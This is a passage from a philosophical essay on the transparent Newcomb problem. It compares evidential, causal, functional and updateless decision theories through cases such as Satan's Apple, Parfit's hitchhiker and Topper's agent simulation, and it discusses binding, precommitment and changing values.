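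Everitt and colleagues extend EDT to a series of choices in two ways. An "action-evidential" agent treats only its next act as evidence about what it will observe, while a "policy-evidential" agent treats its whole future policy as evidence. CDT has only one extension, in which the agent considers what each act causes and doesn't treat the act as evidence about what is already in the box. All three theories allow only policies that the agent would still want to follow at each step.

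The table shows the value that each theory gives to the six possible policies.

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then always leave | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then always take | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, leave | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Look, take only when full | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
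| Look, take only when empty | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |

Both kinds of evidential agent refuse to look inside the boxes, and they then leave the small box behind. The causal agent is indifferent to looking and takes the small box either way.

The evidential agents have different reasons for refusing to look. In this model, the decision to look is not itself evidence about what is in the box. An action-evidential agent therefore expects an even chance of seeing the million if they look, and values looking and then taking at $501,000, much less than the $990,000 they expect if they don't look.

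A policy-evidential agent values looking and then leaving at $990,000 too, because their plan to leave is evidence that the box is full. But they know they wouldn't carry out this plan. If they saw the million, they could get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, and if they saw an empty box, they could get $1,000 by taking the small one. They would take the small box in either case, so they avoid looking. Evaluating whole policies in advance doesn't prevent this, because the agent evaluates their options again after seeing the box.

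Everitt and colleagues think the winning move is to be indifferent to looking and to leave the small box either way. None of their three theories prescribes this, but a follower of UDT would do it.

### The nobleman and the apple

Philosophers have described many other cases in which reasonable choices together produce a bad result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses series of choices that serve a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to those concerns. Hedden calls it diachronic tragedy when a person performs a sequence of actions that is predictably worse, by their own standards, than another they could in some sense have performed. Whether such losses count against the theory that permits them is a separate question.

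Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, adapts Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman. At 20 he is a fervent leftist, but he knows he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. At each age, he prefers to donate to the side he then supports, whatever he does at the other age. But the two donations cancel out, so at both ages he would rather make neither than both. If he follows his preferences each time, he makes both and has nothing left. Hedden compares this to a prisoner's dilemma between his younger and older selves.

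In another case, Satan's Apple, the person's desires never change. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne presented it in 2004, and Meacham (2010) works through a version with numbers in *Binding and Its Consequences*. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, halving the wait between offers, so that he has offered her every piece by the end of two minutes. Each piece gives Eve utility equal to its size. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden and loses 10 units of utility.

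Eve reasons that if she is going to accept infinitely many of the other pieces, she will lose Eden whether or not she accepts the first. If she is going to accept only finitely many of the others, accepting the first won't make her lose Eden. Either way, accepting it gains her half a unit. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she accepts them all. The apple gives her ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 unit and the loss of Eden takes away 10, so she ends at −9. If she had refused every piece, she would have ended at zero.

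She could have done better still by accepting the first ten pieces and then stopping. She would have gained about 0.999 of a unit and stayed in Eden. Eleven pieces would have been slightly better than ten, and so on, so there is no best place to stop. Eve also can't blame any single piece, because refusing only that one would not have kept her in Eden.

Eve wants the same things throughout and learns nothing that would change her mind. But the person at the boxes sees that one is empty. On Christiano's account, seeing this changes what they care about, while on the rival account it changes only which act best serves their existing aims.

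Eve and the nobleman can also make up for an earlier choice with a later one. Eve keeps her place in Eden if she starts refusing before the two minutes are up, however many pieces she has eaten. The nobleman can keep half his inheritance at 60 even if he signed the contract at 20. But the version of the agent who sees the big box empty cannot undo having looked or fill the box.

In this respect the boxes are more like Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. A billionaire offers to pay someone $1 million in the morning if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. By the afternoon they either have the money or don't, so drinking the toxin would gain them nothing. As with the boxes, the reward depends on what a person is prepared to do later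 and comes before they have to do it.

The selves at the boxes also disagree about the outcome, unlike those in Hedden's cases. In his thesis, Hedden calls a sequence tragic if the person prefers some other possible sequence to it at all times. The nobleman's sequence is tragic because at both 20 and 60 he would rather make neither donation than both. Eve's is too, because she would always rather refuse every piece than accept every piece. But the person at the boxes prefers looking and leaving to looking and taking only until they see that the big box is empty. After that they prefer to take, because $1,000 is better than nothing.

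The version who sees an empty big box might still agree with their earlier self that it would have been better not to look, depending on how they imagine the alternative. If they hold fixed that the big box is empty, as followers of EDT and CDT do when they compare acts, closing their eyes and leaving the small box would have gained them nothing, so they have no reason to prefer it. The outcome is then a tragedy only to the earlier self. But they might instead consider what the predictor would have done had she foreseen the blindfold. In that case, she would probably have put $10,000 in the big box, and both selves can wish that the person had never looked, even though the empty-box version still keeps the $1,000.

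## Is the person who takes the small box making a mistake?

The earlier self's disappointment doesn't show that the person who takes the $1,000 made a mistake, because an outcome can be tragic even if no one chose badly. Followers of FDT and UDT think it was a mistake, while followers of CDT and EDT think the money was free and leaving it would have been the mistake. Both sides agree on the payoffs but disagree about whether a policy that pays well gives someone a reason to perform every act it requires, including an act that gains them nothing.

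### Fiona in front of a full box

Yudkowsky and Soares explain FDT through a character named Fiona, who follows it exactly. She faces the full-box rule and a predictor who is wrong 1% of the time, and she can see that the big box is full.

Fiona asks what would be different if her decision procedure gave a different answer on seeing a full box. The predictor forecast that answer by modelling the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Fiona and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither sends a signal to the other, but it would be strange to imagine one giving a different sum while the other still showed 7336. Fiona finds it just as strange to imagine herself acting differently while the forecast stays the same.

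Let q be the probability that she would take the small box if she saw the big one empty. With a $10,000 prize, her two options are then worth

leave: 0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $1,000q = $9,900 + $10q

take: 0.01 × $11,000 + 0.99 × $1,000q = $110 + $990q

Leaving is better by at least $8,810, whatever q is, so she leaves the $1,000.

Oddly, Fiona does this sum while looking at the $10,000. When she considers taking the small box, she imagines a world in which the big one is probably empty, though she can see that it isn't. She hasn't overlooked the evidence, but while most people would use it to rule out possibilities, she uses it only to tell which of her procedure's answers she is now choosing, in this case the answer for a full box.

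*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* traces her choice to this feature alone. In simplified form, the quantities that the two theories maximize are

CDT: the expected payoff, given do(act) and what the person sees

FDT: the expected payoff, given do(rule for acting)

where "do" means setting the item in brackets by hand and working out what else changes as a result. The formula for FDT leaves out what the person sees. FDT also treats identical procedures in different places as one thing, but that makes no difference at the glass boxes. A version of CDT that chose a rule and ignored the observation would leave the small box too. So a critic of Fiona's choice can accept everything about the calculators and still object that she should have used what she saw.

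Fiona's reasoning works only if the forecast depends on how she decides, and a correlation between the two isn't enough. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not change the color of the one in Tokyo. Similarly, a forecast based on bowling scores may not depend on Fiona's reasoning, in which case she would take the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a general method for finding out what depends on a decision procedure, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. It matters less in the transparent Newcomb problem if the story specifies that the predictor models how the person thinks.

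### The same reasoning in front of an empty box

Under the full-box rule, Fiona would take the small box beside an empty one. Under the strict rule, her method gives a different answer.

Never taking the small box is then the policy with the highest average payoff, so a follower of UDT leaves the $1,000 even when they see that the big box is empty. They can say that the predictor fills the big box 99 times in 100 for people who would leave the $1,000 in this situation, and that this is one of the exceptions.

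Someone who applied Fiona's method to this one answer would first have to estimate what they would do if they saw a full box. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a note that they prefer a version of FDT that compares whole policies, though this doesn't affect the problems in their paper. It can matter under the strict rule, where the policy version reaches the same answer as UDT without the estimate.

The reasoning is the same as Fiona's, but it is much harder to accept. Fiona prefers the scenario in which she leaves the small box and the big one is full, and she can see that the big one is full. She has to make the strange assumption that its contents are different only when she considers taking the small box, the option she rejects. The person who sees an empty big box prefers the same scenario, but they can see that they aren't in it. The option they choose, leaving the small box, looks good only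 if they imagine that the big box is full.

Someone who sees that the large box is empty knows that if they leave the small box, the predictor was wrong about them. Leaving it is like buying a lottery ticket on credit and paying for it after losing the draw, when nobody can collect the debt. The ticket may have been an excellent buy, which explains why someone would want to be a person who pays. It is less clear that this gives them a reason to pay after losing.

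Yudkowsky and Soares accept a similar conclusion in another problem, where far more is at stake. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once it is running, only a $1,000 payment from the victim can stop it. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. She always predicts this of people who would pay, so they lose $1,000. She also wrongly predicts it of 0.09% of people who would refuse, so refusers lose $900 on average. Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, therefore refuses even after being blackmailed, when she knows that the blackmailer made an error and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. If the error rate were above 0.1%, she would pay.

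Anyone who thinks Fiona should pay once the letter has arrived will probably also think that the person who sees an empty box should take the $1,000 beside it. In both cases, a policy of refusing benefits people who never face the bad situation and leaves those who do face it worse off.

### If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly from results. Followers of FDT end up richer because they almost always see a full box, while followers of CDT and EDT almost always see an empty one. They write that everyone can agree it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. It would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children for the children's own good.

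Asking what the daughter's parents would want is a good test, but the answer depends on when they hear from her. Before she looks, they should certainly hope that she never takes the small box. If she calls after seeing that the large box is empty, parents who want her to have more money, and who care only about the version of her who is calling, will tell her to take the $1,000.

Defenders of CDT usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. If a powerful person pays people to be irrational, irrational people will be rich, but their wealth isn't evidence that they reason well. Meacham finds this reply unsatisfying because it shows only that CDT is consistent, since a follower of CDT will of course judge the rewarded act irrational. A follower of EDT facing the ordinary problem will answer that the rewarded act is the rational one because it reliably comes with a million dollars.

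Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards people for what she predicts they will do, however they reason. A person can qualify by leaving the small box for any reason, provided they do so predictably. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast her with a predictor who rewards people for following "alphabetical decision theory", a rule that says to pick whichever action comes first in the alphabet. Nobody should change their method of deciding because of that second predictor.

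Wolfgang Schwarz describes a reversed case, in which the people who take both boxes get rich. A reversal can do more or less damage depending on how it works. Suppose a perfect predictor filled the big box if and only if she expected the person to take the small one whatever they saw. Someone who always took the small box would then get $11,000, while someone who always left it out of habit would get nothing. A follower of UDT who knew the rule would take both boxes.

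Yudkowsky and Soares consider a reversed problem in which a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone she expects to take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. A follower of FDT can't adapt to this reversal, and they call such problems unfair. They informally define a fair problem as one in which the person's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the person's behaviour in that problem. They claim that FDT matches or beats its rivals in fair problems, and say that they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair one where it loses.

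They admit that the definition needs work. If someone punishes everybody who acts as a copy of Fiona would, Fiona always loses, even though the punishment depends only on behaviour. The strict rule also requires a broad reading of "the problem at hand", in which what a person would do beside a full box and what they would do beside an empty one are parts of a single problem. Someone who thinks these are separate problems could object that the full-box version loses $10,000 because of what they would have done in a different problem.

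### A population of choosers

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* tests the success argument with a computer simulation. Its author, Noah Topper, says he would rather see the issue settled empirically than by philosophical argument. He starts with 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half FDT. Each agent plays the transparent problem 100 times per generation for prizes of $10,000 and $1,000, against a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

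At the end of each generation, the program copies 1% of the agents, with a bias toward those that have won more, and removes 1%, with a bias toward those that have won less. It also assigns a random theory to one agent in a thousand, so neither type can disappear permanently. FDT takes over so quickly that starting with only CDT followers makes no difference to the population after 200 generations.

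Under the full-box rule, which Topper uses, followers of FDT average $9,910 a round and followers of CDT average $1,100, so a program that breeds agents according to their winnings will soon contain very few followers of CDT.

Topper then varies the conditions. He draws the prizes at random from 1 to 1,000,000 and the predictor's accuracy from between 50% and 100%, and runs the simulation six times for 500 generations. FDT quickly dominates in three of the runs, in which the accuracy is never below 68.9%. With a big prize B, a small prize s and accuracy p, leaving the small box beside a full one pays better on average only if

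B/s > p/(2p − 1).

For prizes of $10,000 and $1,000, this requires an accuracy of about 52.6%. Where the condition fails, a follower of FDT also takes the small box, so neither type has an advantage. If the two prizes are drawn independently and the larger one goes in the big box, the condition holds about 61% of the time, so three wins in six runs is not surprising.

The simulation is a useful check that the advantage persists despite noise and doesn't require a superhuman predictor. It can't change the mind of a CDT follower, who already accepted that people who leave the small box end up richer. It also doesn't address the hardest case, because no agent in it ever leaves the $1,000 when the big box is empty.

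### What should the experiment vary?

In the ordinary Newcomb problem, followers of EDT get rich, and they have long used this as an argument against CDT. Greene argues that their success doesn't vindicate EDT because it doesn't generalize. Once the boxes are transparent, followers of EDT end up as poor as followers of CDT, and someone with a third theory can ask both why they aren't rich.

Frank Arntzenius gives another example, which Meacham reports. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether they will win. A follower of EDT bets on the Red Sox either way, because they would rather win $2 than $1 if they hear "win", and would rather lose $1 than $2 if they hear "lose". Over ten games they can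 expect to lose $7. A follower of CDT ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees every time, and can expect to win $7.

As in the transparent Newcomb problem, followers of EDT lose by responding to what they have learned about the outcome, and they would have done better by following a plan made beforehand. But here, followers of CDT are among those who do well.

Greene wants a theory that does well in all such cases, and calls theories with this aim "success-first". He thinks people should test ways of deciding much as a pharmacist tests drugs, by changing one thing and measuring the results. He takes inspiration from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked pairs of people to name heads or tails without conferring, with a prize for both if they matched. Under standard game theory, they should pick at random, which wins half the time. Most people say heads, so pairs match more often than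 that. Schelling concluded that a rule that works is rational, whatever its justification.

The result of an experiment with the boxes depends on what the experimenter varies. If she varies the act and holds the contents of the big box fixed, taking the small box always adds $1,000. If she varies the decision theory and lets the predictor respond to it, people whose theory requires leaving the small box do far better. Greene concludes that the dispute is about whether to test acts or decision theories. A person can measure success entirely by causes and effects, as in CDT, and still favor leaving the small box, because having a theory that requires leaving it causes the predictor to fill the big box.

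This account describes the disagreement clearly, but it doesn't establish which experiment matters to the empty-box version of the agent. They can't choose a theory in time to influence the predictor. An experimenter who wanted to help them would study only people who had already seen an empty box. In that group, those who take the small box get $1,000 and those who leave it get nothing, whichever theory they follow. The average of $9,900 comes entirely from people who saw a full box.

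### Is it enough to say that they couldn't bind themselves?

A follower of EDT who could commit to a choice before looking would commit to leaving the small box behind. The predictor would foresee this and probably fill the big one. So perhaps nothing is wrong with EDT, and its followers who take the small box just lack the ability to commit in advance.

Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory in this way when they discussed Satan's Apple. Meacham generalizes their defense into the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for people who cannot bind themselves.

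"Binding" here has to mean having an extra option, something like a button the person can press before they look, that leads directly to the outcome the plan would have produced. Meacham considers whether it could mean the willpower to carry out a plan whatever happens, but willpower alone wouldn't help, because a person who always follows EDT can't carry out a plan that EDT forbids at the last step.

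The principle helps EDT more than CDT. Suppose the predictor made her forecast before the person was born. A follower of EDT would still press the button, because pressing it would be excellent news about what is in the box. A follower of CDT would see that pressing it could no longer affect the forecast, and would take the $1,000 as usual. So followers of CDT stay poor even when they can bind themselves, and they can't use the principle as an excuse.

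Meacham thinks we should reject the principle. A problem with a button is a different problem, because it offers different choices. So if a theory leads people to disaster when there is no button, it doesn't help to say that they would have been fine with one.

Meacham compares this with a defense of CDT that few people accept. In Death in Damascus, a man knows that Death will be waiting for him in either Damascus or Aleppo, having chosen the city using a reliable forecast of where he will be. If the man follows CDT, then whichever city he settles on, he has reason to prefer the other. Some defenders of CDT say the trouble goes away if he can toss a coin that Death can't foresee. But such a coin gives a doomed man a 50% chance of survival, which makes this a different problem. Meacham adds that although it would be desirable to have the coin, it would also be desirable to know everything,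 and nobody concludes from that that we can ignore a theory's bad results for people who don't.

The principle may seem attractive because it resembles a more plausible one. If no theory at all could avoid a bad result without binding, it would be unfair to blame a particular theory for the result. But some theories can. Meacham constructs one, "cohesive decision theory", that tells a person to do whatever they would have bound themselves to do. It ranks complete strategies by the person's initial beliefs and desires:

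value of a strategy = Σ (initial probability of each possible world, given the strategy) × (initial value of that world)

The person then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to their present situation. They need no willpower or prior plan. A person who follows the evidential version leaves the small box, whatever they see in the glass boxes.

A natural complaint is that people should act on their current beliefs, not their initial ones. Meacham answers that this begs the question if "should" means what standard decision theory says it means. But a follower of EDT can likewise say that judging acts by initial beliefs begs the question against them. It is also hard to say which beliefs count as initial. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use the first beliefs a person ever had, and prefers something like the beliefs they ought to have with no evidence.

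He concludes that leading people to predictable losses counts against a theory whether or not they could have bound themselves, but that a theory can have demerits and still be the best one available. He lists leaving the small box, even when its contents are visible, among the counterintuitive results of his own theory. His argument removes one defense of EDT, but it doesn't prove that the person who takes the $1,000 chose wrongly.

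### Two deciders

DiGiovanni offers a different defense, based on time-slice rationality, which treats the person before looking and the person after looking as separate decision-makers. They have different evidence, and neither has the authority to say what the other should do.

The later self is therefore choosing a single act, not a sequence of acts or a policy. They know what the box contains, and taking the $1,000 is the better act by their own standards. If the two selves together do worse than they could have done, DiGiovanni says, that is because two deciders made the choices and neither controlled the whole sequence. He says the earlier self should blame their own inability to bind the later one.

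The obvious objection is that the earlier self can simply decide to leave the small box. DiGiovanni agrees that they should if they can fix what the later self will do. But then the later self has nothing left to decide, and we don't need UDT to explain the result. If the earlier self merely forms an intention, the later self can still ignore it. The intention doesn't oblige the later self to leave the box, any more than one person's support for a social norm obliges everyone else to follow it.

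This seems to threaten the everyday practice of acting on earlier intentions. DiGiovanni replies that usually nothing relevant changes between forming an intention and acting on it, so the later self has the same reasons as the earlier one. In other cases, the earlier self changes what the later one wants. Someone who has worked up the will to go to the gym will feel worse about turning back than about going, and someone who promised to keep a friend's secret would feel guilty about telling it. DiGiovanni finds it hard to imagine preparing himself so well that, on seeing the open boxes, he would feel worse about taking both than about taking one.

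He also considers the reply that leaving the small box is part of the policy that makes the most money. He says the policy makes the most money only from the standpoint of someone who doesn't know what is in the box, and the person in front of it does know. Insisting on the standpoint of someone who doesn't know assumes that UDT is correct.

DiGiovanni concedes that it may be wise, before looking, to convince yourself that UDT is true. This is consistent with rejecting UDT, since a false belief can be profitable. But he thinks this justification doesn't cover every case in which people appeal to UDT, because in some of them there was no earlier self who could have wanted to bind the later one. Meacham makes a related point about followers of EDT who have known what is in both boxes from the first moment of their lives. They never expected to gain by leaving the small box, so asking why they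 aren't rich is no objection to them.

A comment on DiGiovanni's essay describes a theory that combines his view with part of FDT. When the big box is closed, people who follow this theory treat their choice as determining the forecast, and they leave the small box. When they can see inside the big box, they give priority to their certainty about its contents and take both. A critic who accepts Fiona's point about the calculators, but not her disregard for what she sees, could adopt this theory.

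### Why not just pay?

Time-slice rationality is harder to accept in Parfit's hitchhiker. Once the driver has brought the hitchhiker to town, by DiGiovanni's standard the self who arrives has no reason to pay her $1,000 unless they want to.

Joe Carlsmith objects that in the desert he would gladly set up a device to make himself pay, such as a bomb that would blow off his arm in town if he didn't. In a passage DiGiovanni quotes, he asks why he shouldn't skip "all this expensive faff with the bomb" and just pay. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that if it is rational to commit yourself to an act, it should also be rational to predictably act as if you had committed. Devices cost money and require foresight, so a person who reliably pays without one gets the same ride for less.

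DiGiovanni answers with another story, in which your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, finds you in town with the driver. The driver is frail and harmless, and demands that she burn $5. You are already safe, and burning the money would do nothing for you. DiGiovanni suggests that asking why the later self doesn't just pay is like asking why your mother doesn't just burn the money.

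The story shows that sharing someone's aims doesn't commit you to paying for a benefit they already have. But it leaves out the driver's prediction. She rescued the hitchhiker because she expected to be paid, while her decision to rescue you didn't depend on whether she expected your mother to burn $5. Suppose instead that she brings people to town only if she predicts that their mothers will burn the money. Then you are alive because your mother is willing to burn $5. Some people will say that your mother should burn it, and others that it is too late to matter, so the story no longer supports either side.

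Unlike a bare intention, the bomb also gives the self in town a new reason to pay, which is to keep their arm. Carlsmith asks whether a person needs this extra reason, and DiGiovanni thinks that without it the person in town has no reason to pay. They agree that, in the desert, it would be better to be someone who will pay.

Most people's sympathy for paying may also come from the moral overtones of the hitchhiker's case, which Yudkowsky and Soares point out: someone who refuses to pay betrays the person who saved their life. They use this to cast doubt on the common intuition that it is rational to pay the driver but also rational to take both boxes. A follower of time-slice rationality can reply that the self in town may care about gratitude and honesty right now, which gives that self an ordinary reason to pay. The predictor, however, has done nothing to earn gratitude from someone who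 sees an empty box.

Carlsmith's question is also weaker when the box is empty. Asking why the version of the agent who sees an empty box doesn't just leave the $1,000 is like asking a hitchhiker why they don't send the fare to a driver who abandoned them.

### Christiano's verdict

Christiano is comfortable using UDT himself, but he sees no strong argument from self-consistency that a person must leave the small box, while others who like UDT often think there is one. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, expect a correct theory of choice to endorse its own use, and they object to CDT because its followers would choose to abandon it before facing certain problems. They report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that a rational person can be inconsistent over time in this way.

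Meacham's version of the test helps explain why Christiano isn't persuaded by it. Meacham also considers it a merit when a theory recommends itself, but he exempts people who expect their desires to change. Someone who now values only the happiness of others, and who expects to care only about money later, will wish their later self followed a different rule, but this doesn't show that the rule is faulty. If seeing an empty box changes what a person cares about, as Christiano believes, the exemption covers that person as well as the creature that gets new goals at midnight.

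If the person has only learned something, the exemption doesn't apply, because their desires stay fixed and they update their beliefs correctly. Under those conditions, Meacham expects a theory to recommend itself. EDT doesn't recommend itself when the boxes are transparent, so a defender has to explain why that doesn't matter. DiGiovanni's explanation is that the two selves mostly share their values but differ in their evidence, and that neither has to be consistent with the other. He and Christiano both excuse the person who takes the $1,000, but for nearly opposite reasons.

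Christiano's comfort with UDT, then, mostly reflects what he wants. Someone whose altruism extends to worlds that aren't real, as his roughly does, has a reason to leave the small box that doesn't depend on consistency, so taking the $1,000 could be a mistake by their own standards. It isn't a mistake for someone who sees the empty box and no longer cares what would have happened to the version of them who saw it full.

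## What would let the two versions cooperate?

Even if the person who takes the $1,000 makes no mistake, their earlier self would pay to prevent them from taking it. With a perfect predictor, a sure way of switching from always taking the small box to never taking it is worth up to $9,000. If the predictor has an error rate of e, that falls to $9,000 − $20,000e, or $8,800 at 1%.

### Binding and resolving

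Schwarz says in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that binding turns the later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without consulting its own information or goals. He thinks a rational person can therefore end up leaving the small box but can't rationally decide to leave it. Their only decision is the earlier one to bind themselves.

Few of Schwarz's students who favored leaving the small box in the ordinary problem reasoned as EDT recommends, and many agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also applied when both boxes were transparent. They argued that committing to leave the small box would make the predictor likely to fill the big one. Schwarz accepts this argument for people who can commit before the prediction, but it gives no reason to leave the $1,000 to someone who never committed and can see that the big box is empty. *Newcomb's problem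 is just a standard time consistency problem* likewise advises people to commit beforehand if they can and to take both boxes if they are deciding in the moment.

Someone who has only resolved to leave the small box still has to decide when they see it. A follower of EDT will compare $1,000 with nothing, and the resolution changes neither figure unless breaking it would hurt. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, one commenter argued that precommitment takes no willpower because a person only has to follow a simple rule. Others doubted that people work like this, and one said that commitments turn out to be weaker than people expect when the time comes to keep them.

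A shaky resolution can still be valuable. Suppose it would hold with probability k beside a full box and, independently, with probability k beside an empty one, and that a perfect predictor foresees whether it would hold in each case. She fills the big box only if it would hold in both. If it would fail beside an empty box, the person finds the big box empty and takes the $1,000. If it would fail only beside a full box, they get nothing. The average payoff is

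10,000k² + 1,000(1 − k) dollars.

This comes to $8,200 if k is 90% and $3,000 if k is 50%. If k is below 10%, the resolution does more harm than good, because it occasionally makes the person leave the $1,000 behind and almost never gets the big box filled.

Binding must also cover the right responses. Under the strict rule, a person who would otherwise take the small box in both situations gains nothing by binding themselves only for a full box, and loses $1,000 by binding themselves only for an empty one. The other fill rules require less binding.

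| Fill rule | Where to leave the small box | Gain with a perfect predictor | Gain at e = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | beside a full box and an empty one | $9,000 | $8,800 |
| Full-box rule | beside a full box | $9,000 | $8,810 |
| Empty-box rule | beside an empty box | $10,000 | $9,790 |

As with Meacham's button, a follower of CDT will pay for a binding device only before the forecast, while a follower of EDT will pay for one until they look, though they can sometimes close their eyes instead. Neither will pay after seeing an empty box, because by then the device would only lose them $1,000. Meacham's rejection of the Binding Principle is compatible with this, since a person can want such a device whether or not lacking one excuses their theory.

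The device also can't adapt to new information. A person who has bound themselves to leave the small box might see that the large box is empty and then learn that the predictor was using the full-box rule. They would still leave the $1,000, even though this benefits no one and their earlier self would have wanted them to take it.

### Binding in case it ever comes up

Few people expect to meet a predictor with two boxes, so Schwarz asks whether a person should bind themselves in advance by becoming someone who leaves the small box in any such problem. He reports that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn endorses doing so, and that the idea leads naturally to theories such as FDT, in which people choose the acts that successful people are disposed to choose.

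His objection is a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the ordinary problem, much as Yudkowsky and Soares's mind reader rewards such people. Everyone, including followers of FDT, should take both boxes in the Revenge case. But people who habitually take one box in the ordinary problem get only $1,000 here, while people who habitually take both get $1,001,000.

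With the smaller prizes and perfect predictors, pre-emptive binding gains $9,000 each time the transparent problem comes up and loses $10,000 each time a similar reversal comes up, so it pays only if the problem is at least 10/9 as likely as its reversal. Schwarz says that without more information about the world, we can't tell which of the two a person is more likely to face.

A reader replied that we can, because people often offer help or trust based on someone's character, while demons who reward untrustworthiness are rare. This is a good reason to become someone who pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, and so to leave the small box when the large one is full. It is a weaker reason to become someone who leaves the small box when the large one is empty. An everyday equivalent would be an employer who hires only people who would still do her a favor after she had turned them down, and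 such employers are also uncommon.

### Keeping the values one already has

If Christiano is right that seeing an empty box changes what a person cares about, the person could try to prevent that change instead. He doesn't think it is always wise to stop one's values from changing, unless doing so means giving up very little, because a person may have complicated relations with their past and future copies. But he thinks it is fairly clear that someone whose values will turn at random into either A or B should be willing to give something up to end up with a suitably weighted mixture of the two.

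Suppose a woman will wake up tomorrow caring only about music or only about wildlife, with equal chances. She will then be able to do either one unit of good for the cause she cares about or three for the other. She will choose the one unit, so each cause gets half a unit on average. If she instead woke caring equally about both, and faced the same choices with the same chances, she would always do the three units of good, and each cause would get one and a half on average. Before knowing how she would wake, someone who cared only about music would therefore prefer that she care equally about both, and so would someone who cared only about wildlife.

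Christiano argues that before looking in the boxes, the person already has the mixture of values, because they care about both versions. They only need to keep those values rather than design a compromise.

Wei Dai asked who the compromise is supposed to be between. If an agent stops their values from changing, their successors will all agree with one another and have nothing to compromise on. If the compromise is instead between the successors the agent would otherwise have had, it needs some justification, since those successors will never exist. The example of the two causes provides one, because people with either set of values would have chosen the mixture in advance. But that choice depends on the three-for-one exchange, and the boxes offer no similar exchange.

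Unlike the automaton, someone who keeps their values still makes a decision when they see the empty box. If they learn that the predictor used the full-box rule, they can take the $1,000 with the earlier self's approval. But keeping their values helps the two versions cooperate only if seeing the box would otherwise have changed those values. If seeing the box only gives them information, their values stay the same anyway, and they take the small box.

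### Freeze or rewind?

If Christiano is right, by the time most people reach the boxes, a lifetime of observations has narrowed their concern. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai considers what such a person should do about the narrowing. An agent who judges by their current values would freeze those values, so that later observations can't narrow them further. But people also ask whether they ought to have the values they have. Someone who decides that the narrowing was a mistake all along might want to undo it by rewinding their values to what they were before.

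The two remedies lead to different choices for someone who has just seen an empty box. If they freeze their values now, they remain indifferent to the version who saw a full box and take the $1,000. Freezing will help them only with later boxes. If they rewind their values to before they looked, they care about both versions again and leave the small box. A predictor who foresaw this would probably have filled the big one. But the standards they hold after looking give them no reason to rewind, so they would need to have arranged it earlier or to think those standards are mistaken.

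It is also unclear where rewinding should stop. Undoing the glance at the boxes is enough to make the two versions cooperate, but if narrowing in response to an observation is a mistake, the earlier narrowings were mistakes too. Dai points out that someone who rewinds to before their first observation is no longer selfish. They would leave the small box and find $10,000 in the big one, but they would have no special wish to keep the money.

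Dai doesn't choose between these remedies. He mentions that people might even keep their "irrational" way of deciding because they value having a decision theory that isn't too alien. Christiano, asked about the same problem eleven years later, favored something close to freezing. He would want to resolve to keep caring about his copies after learning which one he is, but he doesn't particularly want to undo changes that have already happened. He thinks ordinary moral and decision-theoretic arguments would be enough to make copies treat one another fairly well.

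### When one choice is evidence of another

Two similar people may cooperate without changing their values or making binding commitments. If each follows EDT, each can take their own choice as evidence of what the other will do.

Suppose again that two copies can each keep one unit of pleasure or give the other two, and that each thinks there is a probability c that the other will choose as they do. A generous copy expects 2c units, since they receive two if the other is generous too. A selfish copy expects 1 + 2(1 − c), the unit they keep plus two if the other is generous. Generosity is better if 2c > 3 − 2c, so c must be above 75%. A probability that high is plausible for copies whose experiences have differed only since this morning. A follower of CDT would keep the unit at any value of c, because keeping it doesn't cause the other copy to do the same.

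For this reason, one commenter doubted Christiano's claim that fixed values are worth having because they secure win-win trades. The commenter argued that when such trades exist, the selves are probably similar enough to make them through correlated choices, as the two copies can. If so, besides changing which selves are likely to exist, fixed values would mainly add one-way transfers from selves well placed to help to those well placed to receive help. The commenter still thought this was worth doing overall, but some selves would predictably lose.

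If only one of the copies can choose between keeping one unit and giving the other copy two, correlation is no reason to give, because the other copy makes no decision that the choice could be evidence about. A selfish copy therefore keeps the unit, even if the two are exactly alike. A copy who still had the values of the person before the copying would give the other copy the two units, and would be worse off as a result.

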